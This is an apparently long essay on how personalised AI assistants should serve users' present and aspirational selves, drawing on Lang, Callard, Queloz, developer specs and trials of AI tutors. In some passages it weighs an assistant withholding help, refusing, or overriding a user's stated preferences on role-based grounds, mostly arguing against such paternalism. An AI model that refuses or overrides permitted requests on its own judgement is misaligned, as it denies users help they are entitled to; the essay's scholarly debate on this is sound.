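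It is also unclear how much Nora permitted when she said she wanted to become patient. Reminding her of this takes a few seconds and leaves every decision to her, so telling the assistant about the aspiration seems to be enough permission, at least for one reminder an evening. Asking her what she wants Tom to do after he reads the message takes more of her time and may influence her more, since the assistant partly decides what she thinks about by choosing the question. But she can decline to answer, and a general request for help probably permits the question.

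The assistant might instead withhold an easy answer, for example by listing the facts about the missed deadlines and asking Nora to write the first sentence herself. Pupils expect this from a tutor because they signed up for practice. Nora has made no such clear arrangement, and she wouldn't get what she asked for tonight, so the assistant should do this only if she has agreed to it. Some people arrange it for themselves. *This ChatGPT prompt stopped me from sending an angry message* (Caswell, 2026) describes a prompt for slowing down emotional reactions before replying in an argument. One satisfied writer isn't evidence that the prompt works for other people, but it hardly seems paternalistic, because Caswell chose the rule and can drop it at any time.

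Nora's wish to be patient would justify an outright refusal only if she had explicitly asked for one in advance, and even then refusing would achieve little, because she can type the message herself. If the assistant has another reason to refuse, such as a threat against Tom in the message, it should give that reason. If it cited her wish to be patient instead, it would be using her aspiration as a pretext.

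### Scope and withdrawal

Any permission Nora has given is for a particular purpose. If she wants to be patient at work, the assistant doesn't have permission to comment on how she talks to her mother or what she eats, even if it finds a pattern connecting them. Vague aspirations are riskier. Someone who asks for help becoming a better person has said almost nothing about which parts of their life are open to comment, so the assistant should ask before it moves into a new one.

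She must also be able to withdraw. Lang argues that nobody can coherently use personalisation to submit to a dictatorial assistant, and compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument that selling oneself into slavery defeats the freedom that was supposed to justify the sale. People choose a personalised adviser to help them live better by their own lights. An adviser that disregards their perspective and experience no longer does that, whatever they agreed to at the start. Lang applies this even to people who believe in objective moral facts and think the AI knows those facts better than they do.

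The argument allows people to restrict their own future choices in modest ways. Odysseus had his crew bind him to the mast and ignore his pleas so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Nora could similarly ask the assistant to hold any angry draft until morning, however much she protests. This covers one kind of message for one night, and she can still write to Tom without the assistant's help. An instruction to ignore her protests for a year would be much closer to the arrangement Lang rules out.

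Under Lang's proposal, a co-reasoning adviser doesn't veto the user's choices, but it may refuse to revise its model of her aspirations until she gives reasons for the change, and it asks for more reasons if the change is large and sudden. That is sensible when it affects only what the adviser believes about her. But Nora shouldn't have to persuade the assistant before it stops the reminders. She may be unable to say why patience no longer appeals to her, and Lang accepts that people sometimes have no answer to such questions. The assistant can doubt that she has really changed her mind and still stop reminding her when she tells it to.

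### Bad aspirations

Nora could instead have asked for help becoming ruthless. Lang discusses a more extreme example, a eugenicist who sincerely believes that the highest good is to eradicate all disability, by forced sterilisation if necessary. An adviser built to close the gap between him and his aspirational self might make him more determined and effective. Callard could say that he isn't an aspirant, because nobody can learn a value that doesn't exist. But this distinction does little to help a designer, because the eugenicist would use the adviser in the same way.

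Lang considers several replies. One is to accept the problem as a consequence of a technology that people can use well or badly. Another is to exclude values that are clearly outside present-day moral debate, much as commercial chatbots refuse to help with murder. Lang admits that this would still allow many doubtful aspirations. Many young Americans say they want to be online influencers, and if the typical influencer is vain and materialistic, an adviser that helps them pursue that goal might make them more so. Lang is reluctant to exclude such values, because personalised advisers are meant to serve people who disagree about what is worth wanting.

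Lang is more persuaded by the reply that co-reasoning isn't flattery. The adviser would question the eugenicist closely, and if people tend to give up bad values when they examine them, he should end up better than he would have alone. Lang also suggests, again in the spirit of Mill, that people give up a value more decisively when they have taken it seriously and been disappointed than when somebody refused to let them try it.

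This argument is fairly persuasive about the would-be influencer, who may soon find attention from strangers dull, but much less so about the eugenicist, because his experiment would harm other people. Lang offers no evidence that self-examination weakens bad values, and a clever fanatic might use the questioning to improve his arguments. Designers therefore need the exclusions when an aspiration threatens other people. Lang's preferred reply better suits aspirants who are mainly risking their own time.

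*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, a position paper about the values of whole societies, proposes drawing the line at a fixed minimum of factual accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would train AI to meet that minimum and leave room for differences of value above it. For a single user, honesty would be a useful limit. An assistant could help someone become an influencer and still tell them how few people earn a living that way. Lawfulness alone would be a poor safeguard against the eugenicist, since several governments once carried out forced sterilisations under their own laws.

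None of this favours serving the present self, because people make cruel requests as well as cruel plans, and an assistant needs limits for both. But long projects add a danger. Each step towards ruthlessness, such as a firmer email or a tougher negotiation, might look harmless, and an assistant that judged every request separately wouldn't notice where the steps were leading.

### Letting the role decide

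A different approach is to ask what job the AI is doing rather than which self it should serve. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose that developers hold each AI system to standards that fit its role in society, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on those standards. They reject the common assumption that developers should align AI with the preferences of a user, a developer or humanity at large. They argue that preferences don't capture the full meaning of people's values, and that the standard theory of rational choice doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable.

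We already judge human helpers by their role. A secretary who is asked for an angry letter types it, perhaps after showing some doubt. A piano teacher declines to play a pupil's exercise for her, and nobody calls this paternalism, because the pupil came for lessons. An AI secretary and an AI tutor could therefore treat the same person differently without any theory about her present and future selves. For the same reason, a tutor needs no special permission to withhold an answer.

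The approach helps less with Nora, who uses one assistant both for her letters and for her efforts to be patient. Before the assistant can apply the standards of a role, it has to work out whether she wants a secretary or a coach tonight, which is nearly the original question. Negotiated standards might also permit things that she wouldn't. For example, her employer has a stake in how AI coaches behave and might want her to be patient for its own reasons.

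Roles therefore seem most useful as a source of defaults that the user can change. Laukkonen and colleagues, who draw on this work, go further and allow that role-appropriate standards may sometimes override people's preferences. Overriding a preference is reasonable for a tutor whose pupil wants the answers to tomorrow's exam, but much harder to defend for a coach whose adult client wants to stop.

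### What developers have written down

Two leading AI companies have published long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's is *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company also uses to train its Claude models. Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a user's immediate request, the goals behind it and any unstated standards the answer should meet. They also want it to respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life, and to give weight to their long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest".

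Their examples mostly concern programming. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want a lesson in how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own abilities. Under these principles, Claude might well remind Nora of what she said a month ago, but it would have little basis for refusing to draft the message.

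OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI organised the new version around five values, one of which is human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to serving the work of changing.

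*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a new passage in which OpenAI notes that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. When appropriate, GPT can point this out and help the user think. But OpenAI doesn't want GPT to act as if the user had already made a choice that GPT has only predicted, and it warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. This rules out serving an aspirational self that the AI has guessed at, but allows the kind of reminder and question that Nora might have asked for.

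The rules on memory also affect how GPT should treat long-term goals. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, reports that GPT shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one. GPT should also distinguish what users have said from what it has inferred, and inferred preferences must never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. So if GPT had only inferred from old conversations that Nora would like to be calmer, it should follow tonight's request even if the two conflict. KIberblick also quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always behave as its constitution describes.

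Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have overdetermined answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases. The angry email seems to be one of them, since few people would object to an assistant that mentions the user might regret sending it and then lets them decide. The user in that example hasn't asked for anything in advance. Nora's case becomes difficult if she explicitly asked the assistant a month ago to slow her down and tonight tells it just as explicitly to stop.

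## Telling a lapse from a change of mind

Suppose Nora tells the assistant tonight to stop slowing her down, because trying to become patient was naive. The assistant can stop the reminders at once, but it still has to work out whether she has changed her mind. If she has, its advice next week shouldn't assume that she cares about being patient. If she is only angry, she may be annoyed on Monday to find that it discarded a month's work because of one bad evening.

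Lang calls this difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and keep the values its user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt the values she professes now. The problem arises because the adviser relies on models of her present self and her aspirational self, and either model can be wrong or out of date. Lang imagines the adviser building both models from questionnaires and interviews, and perhaps from search histories, purchases and fitness trackers. Combining self-reports with behavioural data seems best to Lang, because behavioural data leave out much of what matters to people, while self-reports may be dishonest or mistaken.

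The assistant can check its model of the present Nora against what she does, but it can't check its model of the patient Nora she wants to become, because that person doesn't exist yet. Her description of that person is vague, since it doesn't cover missed deadlines. It may be incoherent if she wants both never to hurry anyone and to run the fastest team in the building, or romanticised if she pictures a calm that no busy person has. It may also change. Lang notes that a value can lose its appeal once a person knows it better, and that values can shift so gradually that people notice only when a conflict reveals the change. We accept such changes as real when we let people rewrite their wills, divorce or withdraw consent, so an adviser has to be able to revise both models.

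### The lapsed vegetarian

Lang works through the problem with a vegetarian who has gone back to eating meat. According to the adviser's models, she still aspires to give it up. She asks whether to eat the meat dish a host has offered her, and the adviser appeals to her aspiration. She answers that she doesn't identify with the person it has described. She isn't asking it to put tonight's appetite ahead of her ideals. She is denying that these are her ideals. Lang sees three possible explanations:

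- The model was wrong. Perhaps she only ever wanted to be more thoughtful about what she eats.
- She has changed. She did want to be a vegetarian, but now she doesn't.
- She is excusing a lapse. She still believes that she shouldn't eat meat, but she finds it easier to disown the ideal than to admit that she is failing to live up to it.

Lang thinks the adviser can easily tell a wrong model of a person from a real change in her if she is honest and knows herself well. "I never wanted that" suggests the model was wrong, and "I no longer want that" suggests she changed. But someone excusing a lapse will say one of the same two things, and she may believe it.

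Lang borrows an example from the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu to show how similar a lapse and a change of mind can look. A man sets his adviser to follow utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Its advice is so demanding that he settles for a milder view. He may have discovered what he really believes, or he may have slipped from "I find this intolerably hard to live by" to "this theory asks too much of people" while still believing, in his better judgement, that it doesn't. Living up to a value often involves sacrifices that feel intolerable at the time, so the feeling alone doesn't show which has happened.

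An adviser that always held someone to her earlier ideal would fail the vegetarian who had thought the matter through and concluded that eating meat from a careful farm is acceptable. It would treat her reasons as signs of a lapse, so nothing she said could change its advice. An adviser that always followed her latest statement would give up her ideal the first time she was tempted by meat. It would also hear about the ideal mostly when she was finding it hard to keep. Nora seldom opens a conversation to say that patience still seems worthwhile, but she does bring it up when Tom misses a deadline. If the assistant always believed her latest statement, she would lose the aspiration in the situations where she wanted help with it.

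### Two ways of valuing at once

Lang uses Callard's account of weakness of will to explain what a lapse is. Callard told the interviewer Richard Marshall that this puzzle led her to aspiration. Suppose a woman on a diet eats a cookie she knows she would be better off leaving. The usual explanation is that she weighed the taste against her health, found that health mattered more, and ate the cookie for its taste anyway. Callard objects that this counts the taste twice. The woman already took it into account when she decided against the cookie, so she can't use it again as a reason to eat. Callard concludes that the reason the woman acts on never entered her deliberation. It belongs to a second way of valuing things, and she can't combine reasons from the two.

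Callard calls this intrinsic conflict, in which each way of valuing hides the other, much as people looking at the duck-rabbit drawing can't see both animals at once. In most conflicts, a person can compare the options. Lang imagines a visitor who has one day in a town with wonderful hiking trails and a world-class orchestra. She has to choose, but her love of hiking doesn't make the concert look worthless. When the vegetarian thinks as a vegetarian, though, the taste of the stew is irrelevant to whether she should eat it, but it is what matters when she thinks as someone who loves stew. The dominant way of valuing is the one she endorses when she deliberates, and the other is subordinate. In a lapse, she acts on the subordinate one while still citing the dominant one as what matters.

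A weak-willed person and an aspirant can both have such a conflict, but they respond to it differently. The weak-willed vegetarian eats the stew, and a strong-willed one refuses it despite wanting it. Both act in spite of the conflict and leave it unresolved. The aspirant tries to resolve it by coming to see food differently. Callard describes her as trying to see the world through the eyes of someone who already has the value. The same person can aspire and lapse. Nora might spend Monday trying to notice what her colleague gets out of listening, and shout at Tom on Tuesday. Her lapse wouldn't show that she had stopped aspiring. On Lang's reading of Callard, people lapse because they haven't yet fully acquired the new value.

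Lang recommends that an adviser support the dominant way of valuing by default, because the user endorses it on reflection and has often lived by it for a long time. This suits the vegetarian, but it can work against an aspirant. Nora used to think patience was just slowness, and her suspicion that her colleague had found something good began as the subordinate view. An adviser following the default would have favoured speed at that point. Lang recognises this danger and says the default must be open to challenge, since a subordinate view may be a new aspiration that the person can't yet defend.

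The standard example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's novel and lies to the men hunting for runaways. Huck believes this is wrong and feels guilty, so by his own standards he is being weak. Most readers think he is doing the right thing. A personalised adviser that modelled Huck's aspirational self on the principles he professed would see that he was breaking them out of affection, felt bad about it and couldn't justify it. It would conclude that he had lapsed and help him turn Jim in.

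Nora's anger might be a minor case of the same thing. Suppose Tom's missed deadlines have kept Priya, a junior colleague, at her desk until ten at night. Nora may feel ashamed of her temper and unable to explain it, yet be starting to care about a kind of fairness that her idea of patience left out.

### "That's not who I am"

People who lapse often disown the lapse instead of the ideal. In *Backsliding and Bad Faith* (Journal of Ethics & Social Philosophy, 2023), the philosopher Justin White discusses Samantha, who has resolved to stop apologising when she isn't wrong but apologises anyway in the next tense conversation. She might say "That's not who I am", and White asks whether that could be true.

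White answers by distinguishing two sides of a person's identity. One is the description under which she values herself, which Samantha changed when she made her resolution. The other is how situations strike her before she has time to think. This changes more slowly, so a tense room still seems to her to call for an apology. White calls what remains of the old outlook a residual identity. Her apology makes sense to her, unlike a muscle spasm, and that is partly why it disappoints her. She can truthfully say "That's not who I am" as long as she also admits that she still is that person to some extent.

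White then imagines a father who agrees to stay late at work on the night of a family event he had promised to attend. The same act can have very different backgrounds:

- A self-ignorant father believes that he balances work and family well, and hasn't noticed that work nearly always wins.
- A resigned father knows that he works too much but thinks he can't change. He says, "That's just who I am."
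- An aspiring father has admitted the habit and is trying to change it. He still feels the pull of work, but he now feels the pull of home as well.
- A father in denial half knows that his family is right to call him a workaholic, and brushes them off.

All of them except the resigned father might say "That's not who I am." An aspiring father says it to renew his commitment, while a father in denial says it to end the discussion. An assistant therefore learns little from the sentence. It would learn more from whether he is willing to consider the accusation, and from what he does the next time his boss asks him to stay.

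Resignation also adds a possibility to Lang's three. Suppose Nora says, "Forget it, I'm just an impatient person," because she has stopped believing that she can change. The assistant's model of her may have been right, she may still think patience is worth having, and she isn't just excusing one bad evening. Asking whether she ever really wanted to be patient wouldn't address that loss of belief, and an easier next step might help her more. White distinguishes resignation from a kind of acceptance in which people acknowledge a trait and take responsibility for it. An assistant shouldn't treat that kind of acceptance as a defeat.

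The opposite mistake is possible too. White points out that people can go on valuing themselves under a description that no longer shapes how they see the world. Nora might sincerely say for years that she is working on her patience when she no longer is. An assistant that questioned her only when she disowned the aspiration would never find this out.

### Reasoning it through with Nora

Lang's solution is co-reasoning, for which Lang suggests some basic rules but not a complete set. If someone held a value last month, the adviser should expect her to hold it now unless something has changed. Each side must be able to justify what it says, and a sudden, large change needs more explanation than a small one. Nora has to give the assistant reason to believe that patience is no longer her ideal, but she doesn't have to prove that it is a bad one.

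Suppose the assistant stops the reminders, drafts the message to Tom and asks whether Nora has a few minutes to talk about the goal. She agrees. It first asks whether she used to want to be patient at work or whether it had misunderstood her. "No, I did want it," she says. If she is right about that, the assistant hadn't simply misunderstood her. It asks how she felt when she saw its last reminder. "Told off," she says. Then it asks what has changed, and she answers, "Patience just means that Tom gets away with it."

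That is a weak reason for abandoning the project overnight, and the assistant has to explain its doubt. "You said nearly the same thing twice this month," it tells Nora, "and both times you took it back the next morning. What's different tonight?" She rejects the comparison. "Those times I was just tired. Tonight I found out that Priya has been staying until ten to finish his work."

This is new, and the assistant should give it weight. It asks whether Nora wants to stop learning to listen to people, or to stop making Priya bear the burden of Nora's patience with Tom. After some thought, Nora says it's the second, and that she would still like to know what her colleague gets out of listening. The assistant keeps patience in its model of her aspirational self, but corrects the model so that it doesn't count it as a failure of patience when she tells Tom plainly how his delays affect Priya.

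If Nora had asked only to leave Tom out of the reminders, the assistant could have accepted such a small change without asking questions. If she had said, "I don't know, I'm just done with it," Lang would want the assistant to keep its models unchanged until it learned more.

### What the questions can miss

Invented conversations tend to go well, but in a real one the assistant might have to rely on signs that are easy to misread. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed oneself points to a lapse, while feeling distant from the old ideal points to a real change. But Huck's case shows that someone who feels guilty may be changing for the better, so Lang treats guilt as evidence that other evidence can outweigh.

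White discusses an example, adapted from the philosopher Gary Watson, that makes guilt look even less reliable. A man stops believing that his sexual desires are the work of the devil, but he may still find sex repulsive. Any guilt he felt afterwards would be left over from a view he had sincerely given up. A feeling of distance can mislead too, since exhausted people often feel remote from everything they care about. Such feelings give an assistant a reason to ask whether someone has lapsed or changed their mind, but they aren't enough to determine which.

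Co-reasoning may also favour people who argue well. A barrister could make a good case for whatever she felt like doing tonight. Someone who is shy, or writing in a second language, might have really changed their mind but only manage to say "it isn't me any more". Lang mentions people with little self-insight or little capacity for long discussion as a subject for further work.

Aspirants have this problem even when they are articulate. If Jane had needed to justify a sudden interest in music before an adviser would take it seriously, she would have failed. Requiring such a justification can protect an existing aspiration from excuses, but it can also stop a new one from starting. Lang adds that aspirants may disown an aspiration by mistake, because they can't yet see how the advice they are getting serves it. Nora might reject a good suggestion for that reason, and the assistant couldn't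 then tell from her inability to explain herself whether she had changed.

Repeated questions could also wear people down. The assistant can keep asking politely all night, but Nora needs to sleep. If she says "Fine, keep the goal" just so she can go to bed, the assistant can't conclude that she still wants the goal. A fifth question, even a reasonable one, can feel coercive to someone who only wants to stop, though Lang calls the demand for reasons constructive friction.

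A sensible limit would be one short conversation, with any follow-up at a time Nora chooses. If she goes silent or gives in, the assistant shouldn't record that as agreement. It would sometimes be wrong about her under these limits, but that seems acceptable because she can correct it later, and what she says on a calm morning is better evidence. Until then, the assistant could give its advice without assuming that she has either kept the aspiration or dropped it.

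### Deciding, predicting and learning

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, gives a reason to doubt what we have assumed so far, that Nora either has or hasn't changed her mind and the assistant only has to find out which. Truths about geography fit together, so anyone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can infer that Prague is east of Paris. A language model could in principle use such connections to fill gaps in what it has learned. But values often conflict, and according to Queloz we can't work out from some of them how much weight the others should have in a particular case, so the person who has to act must judge what matters most to her.

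Queloz distinguishes two questions that "What should I do?" can express. The first is about which action the relevant considerations favour, and a friend or an AI can answer it. The second is what to do now, given that answer, and only the person herself can settle it. Even if she resolved always to obey the AI, she would still face the second question, because she would have to decide when and how to act.

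In Queloz's example, a person choosing between careers in philosophy and consulting may still have no clear answer after considering everything that favours each. If she then chooses philosophy because certain considerations matter more to her, she learns something about herself that may have become definite only as she deliberated. Nobody could have inferred it from her earlier opinions. Nora may be in the same position tonight. Perhaps she has neither kept nor abandoned her aspiration, and will settle the matter partly by how she treats Tom tomorrow. In that case, none of Lang's three explanations is true yet.

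This is the background to Queloz's complaint that a personalised model tries to predict what the person has to decide. *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (Queloz, 2025) argues that both personalised and general-purpose advisers have fundamental limits for this sort of reason. Lang replies that co-reasoning leaves the decision to the user, and also appeals to Callard. Lang argues that if deliberation can't resolve an intrinsic conflict, people have to resolve it by deciding.

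Callard doesn't draw that conclusion. She told Marshall that making oneself into a new person has "less the character of deciding and more the character of learning". If Nora simply has to decide whether patience matters to her, a prediction can't stand in for her decision. But if she is learning what is good about patience, someone who already knows may see where she is heading before she does, as an experienced music teacher might with Jane. An AI could perhaps make the same prediction. Nora would still have to do the learning, so Queloz would be right that the AI can't replace her, though not simply because she has a decision to make.

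Callard's account also implies a limit to what co-reasoning can achieve. If Nora can't add up the reasons from two ways of valuing, exchanging reasons with an assistant won't show her which way is better. It can help her notice which one she is using and point her to things she has overlooked. In the invented conversation, she made progress when she mentioned Priya, not when she weighed patience against anger. She will have to listen to people herself to find out what her colleague enjoys about it.

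In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz objects to Lang that the two parties to co-reasoning have unequal power. An adviser with superhuman recall can tell its user that she felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that today's statement is an outlier. The adviser may be wrong, but she will find it hard to resist. Lang replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025) that overwhelming evidence ought to be hard to resist, and compares the adviser to 30 close friends and relatives who all remember the same thing, or to a thorough diary that shows the same pattern.

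The comparison can show what Nora used to think. But any real change of mind looks like an exception at first, so the 132 occasions can't show whether today is the start of a change or another lapse. Her years of impatience would also have counted against her first inkling that her colleague had a point. Her friends may also know things she never typed, such as how unhappy the effort has been making her. If the assistant cites the number, it should also tell her how many of those 132 statements she made when being patient was hard for her.

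Someone also has to decide what counts as a good enough reason for a change. Lang thinks users can't personalise this standard. If Nora persuaded the adviser to adopt a new theory of how values change, it would have to use the old theory to judge whether her reasons were good enough. Designers therefore have to choose a theory in advance, and Lang suggests they tell users which one, perhaps by advertising the product as "Callardian" and explaining in plain terms what that means. Queloz wants the public to be able to contest the rules such advisers follow, and Lang agrees, with some reservations about how far democratic control should go.

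## AI tutors and music recommenders

Designers of AI tutors face an easier version of the problem that Nora posed. A pupil who types "What is the answer?" into a chatbot wants the answer, but the teacher set the problem so that the pupil would learn to solve it, and most pupils know that. A designer can therefore see what the help is for without first choosing a theory of how values change. Researchers can test whether the help worked by giving pupils an exam without the AI.

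An AI tutor might improve a student's performance (how well they do with the AI's help) or their skill (how well they do without it). It might also lead them to care about the subject. A good AI tutor could greatly improve Brad's performance and skill, and he might still never listen to another symphony after the exam. Jane needs skill too, but she enrolled in order to come to care about music. We can learn a good deal about performance and skill from the trials of AI tutors, but very little about whether students come to care about what they study.

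### What happens when the AI goes away

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a trial of two AI tutors with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The trial covered about 50 maths classes and four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

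The classes differed only in what pupils could use while they practised. Some had their textbook and notes. Others had "GPT Base", an ordinary chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which ran the same model with extra instructions. Teachers had supplied it with correct solutions and common mistakes, and it was supposed to give hints without revealing the answer. The table shows the average scores out of 100, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

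| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised students' practice performance by 48 per cent but lowered their exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice performance, and its hints prevented the drop in exam scores, but students scored no measurably better than they would have with a textbook.

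Pupils' most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" Bastani and colleagues think it more likely that pupils used the chatbot as a crutch, skipping the thinking that practice is for, than that its mistakes misled them. It answered correctly only about half the time, but they found no clear sign that pupils did worse in the exam on the kinds of problem where its reasoning most often went wrong.

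The pupils also misjudged the effect. Those with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better in the exam, though they hadn't. This is worrying for aspirants, who often have little but their own sense of progress to guide them. If Jane used an AI that explained every symphony to her, she might mistake what she had read about the music for an improvement in her listening.

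A trial at Harvard had a better result. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) describes how Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and their colleagues taught 194 students two physics lessons in consecutive weeks. In the first week, half the students worked on problems in groups in class with an instructor's guidance, and the other half worked through a similar lesson at home with an AI tutor. The groups swapped the following week. On the tests after the lessons, students averaged 4.4 with the AI tutor and 3.6 with the class. They learned about twice as much from the tutor, measured against what they knew beforehand.

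Kestin's team wrote detailed instructions for each lesson, and KQED reports that the tutor encouraged students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Students also worked at their own pace, which Kestin and Miller consider one of the tutor's advantages. It is hard to know how much of the gain came from the AI and how much from being able to slow down.

The Turkish and Harvard results are compatible. The Turkish pupils used AI to practise material a teacher had just reviewed, and the comparison group had a textbook. The Harvard students used it to learn new material, and the comparison was a class that moved at one speed. Neither trial shows what students could do months later, and each Harvard student had only one lesson with the tutor. Kestin and colleagues published the Harvard study in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, according to the Center for Engaged Learning.

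### Longer and larger trials

The strongest evidence on skill now comes from Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. They studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis, between spring 2025 and spring 2026. They asked instructors to design whatever AI help they thought their own students needed, and randomly chose which classes would start at once and which would wait a term. Many instructors built coaches that asked questions or tutors that set practice problems. Others had students interview simulated clients.

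Li and colleagues compared results from exams that students sat without AI with results from earlier years. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations more in the classes with AI than in the others, which would put an average student ahead of about 63 per cent of the class. The likely range was wide, from 0.06 to 0.59. Still, the trial lasted for whole terms and tested skill without AI, so it deserves more weight than studies of a single session. Li and colleagues plausibly credit the instructors' knowledge of their own students, but the trial had no group with a standard chatbot, so it can't show that the instructors' involvement made the difference. It also couldn't show which designs worked best.

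An AI tutor can also match a human one over a short period. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 students on questions in the style of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Some students had an hour with a human tutor on a video call, some spent an hour typing to one of 13 AI tutors, and a control group watched unrelated videos. On a later test taken without help, the students with AI tutors got about 1.5 to 2 more questions right out of 27 than the control group. Their gains were statistically equivalent to those from human tutoring overall, but not on the verbal questions alone. The cheapest AI cost about seven cents a session. An hour of exam preparation tests only a narrow part of teaching, but it is a kind of help that many students pay for.

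Other results from 2026 mostly agree that AI can build skill when students use it to study. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI during a learning session scored higher on a test afterwards and still had a smaller lead a week later. Students with AI access broke the test's rules more often, but excluding the rule-breakers didn't remove the gain. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports higher science scores among British pupils who revised with an AI platform called Medly (13.95 marks against 11.39). That result is less secure because nearly a third of the pupils never took the final test, and more of those pupils were in the group without Medly.

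Other studies have also found the harm that Bastani and colleagues reported. In one of the experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on maths problems, about half of them with an AI assistant. After the assistant was removed, those who had used it solved 71 per cent of the final problems, while the others solved 77 per cent. Those who had used it also seemed to skip more problems, although that difference could have been due to chance. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from nearly three years to link ChatGPT to shorter study times and less learning on a commercial maths platform. This observational study can't rule out other causes as firmly as an experiment could, but it shows how students behave when no researcher has designed the tool for them.

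Losing persistence might matter more to an aspirant than losing a few marks. Jane has to sit through a lot of music before she enjoys it, and if an assistant gets her used to quick results, she may give up sooner. The experiment didn't test this, since its participants solved maths problems for a short time and had no reason to want to love maths.

### Whether students came to care

Several of these projects measured something that people might take for interest in the subject, or plan to.

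| Study | What it measured | Over what period |
|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues, as reported by Harvard Gazette | Students' own ratings of engagement, enjoyment and motivation | One lesson with the AI |
| Li and colleagues | Attendance, homework and online activity, and course ratings | A term |
| Northcutt and colleagues | How many messages students sent | An hour |
| OpenAI's study in Estonia, under way in March 2026 | Persistence and "autonomous motivation" | Several months |

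The Harvard students said they felt more engaged and more motivated to learn with the AI tutor. This is the most encouraging of the four results, but enthusiasm after a pleasant lesson may not last, especially when the teaching method is new. Kestin would have had to ask the students again much later to find out whether any of them had come to care about physics.

Li and colleagues found no detectable change in engagement or course satisfaction, even though exam scores rose. This suggests that students can learn more without engaging more or liking the course more. It doesn't prove that the AI left their interest unchanged. Students can attend every lecture because they fear failing, and a student who has come to love statistics may read about it at home, which attendance records don't capture.

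The students' comments to Li and colleagues sound more like Brad than like Jane. When asked what they valued in the AI tools, 49 per cent of respondents mentioned practice and exam preparation, and about 6 per cent mentioned interactivity and engagement. A few instructors noticed that use rose as deadlines approached. We can't tell from this evidence which students hoped to get more out of the course, because aspirants work to deadlines too, and Jane needed a grade to keep her listening. In six classes, the AI tools asked students to reflect on why the course mattered to them personally. That comes closest to helping someone aspire, and it would be worth testing by itself.

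Wanting to use a tutor again is also different from wanting to learn more of the subject. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (2025), pupils learning English in four high-school classes were more satisfied with AI homework sessions than with ordinary homework and wanted to keep using the system. They may have come to like English, or just preferred chatting to filling in worksheets.

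OpenAI says in *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) that a rise in short-term recall might come with a loss of persistence or motivation that an exam wouldn't detect. It has designed a set of measures with the University of Tartu and a Stanford research group, and planned to test them on nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. The measure of autonomous motivation concerns how far students shape their own studies instead of following the model's lead. But a student could plan her own studies independently and still have no aim beyond passing.

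What students do voluntarily would be a better sign that they care about a subject. Researchers could check a year later whether students had chosen another course in it or read about it without an assignment. They could also ask what the students now see in the subject that they hadn't seen before. Even then, a student might take more statistics because she found that she was good at it and that it pays well. To distinguish her from an aspirant, researchers would also need to know her reasons, preferably from both before and after the course.

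### Study modes

The makers of the main chatbots have built something like GPT Tutor into their products. OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT in July 2025. It asks questions, offers hints and prompts students to reflect (Axios, *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers*, 2025). If a student asks outright for the answer, it reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn. *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026) describes Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini, in similar terms. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Study Mode for ChatGPT* compares OpenAI's feature with a learning mode in Anthropic's Claude.

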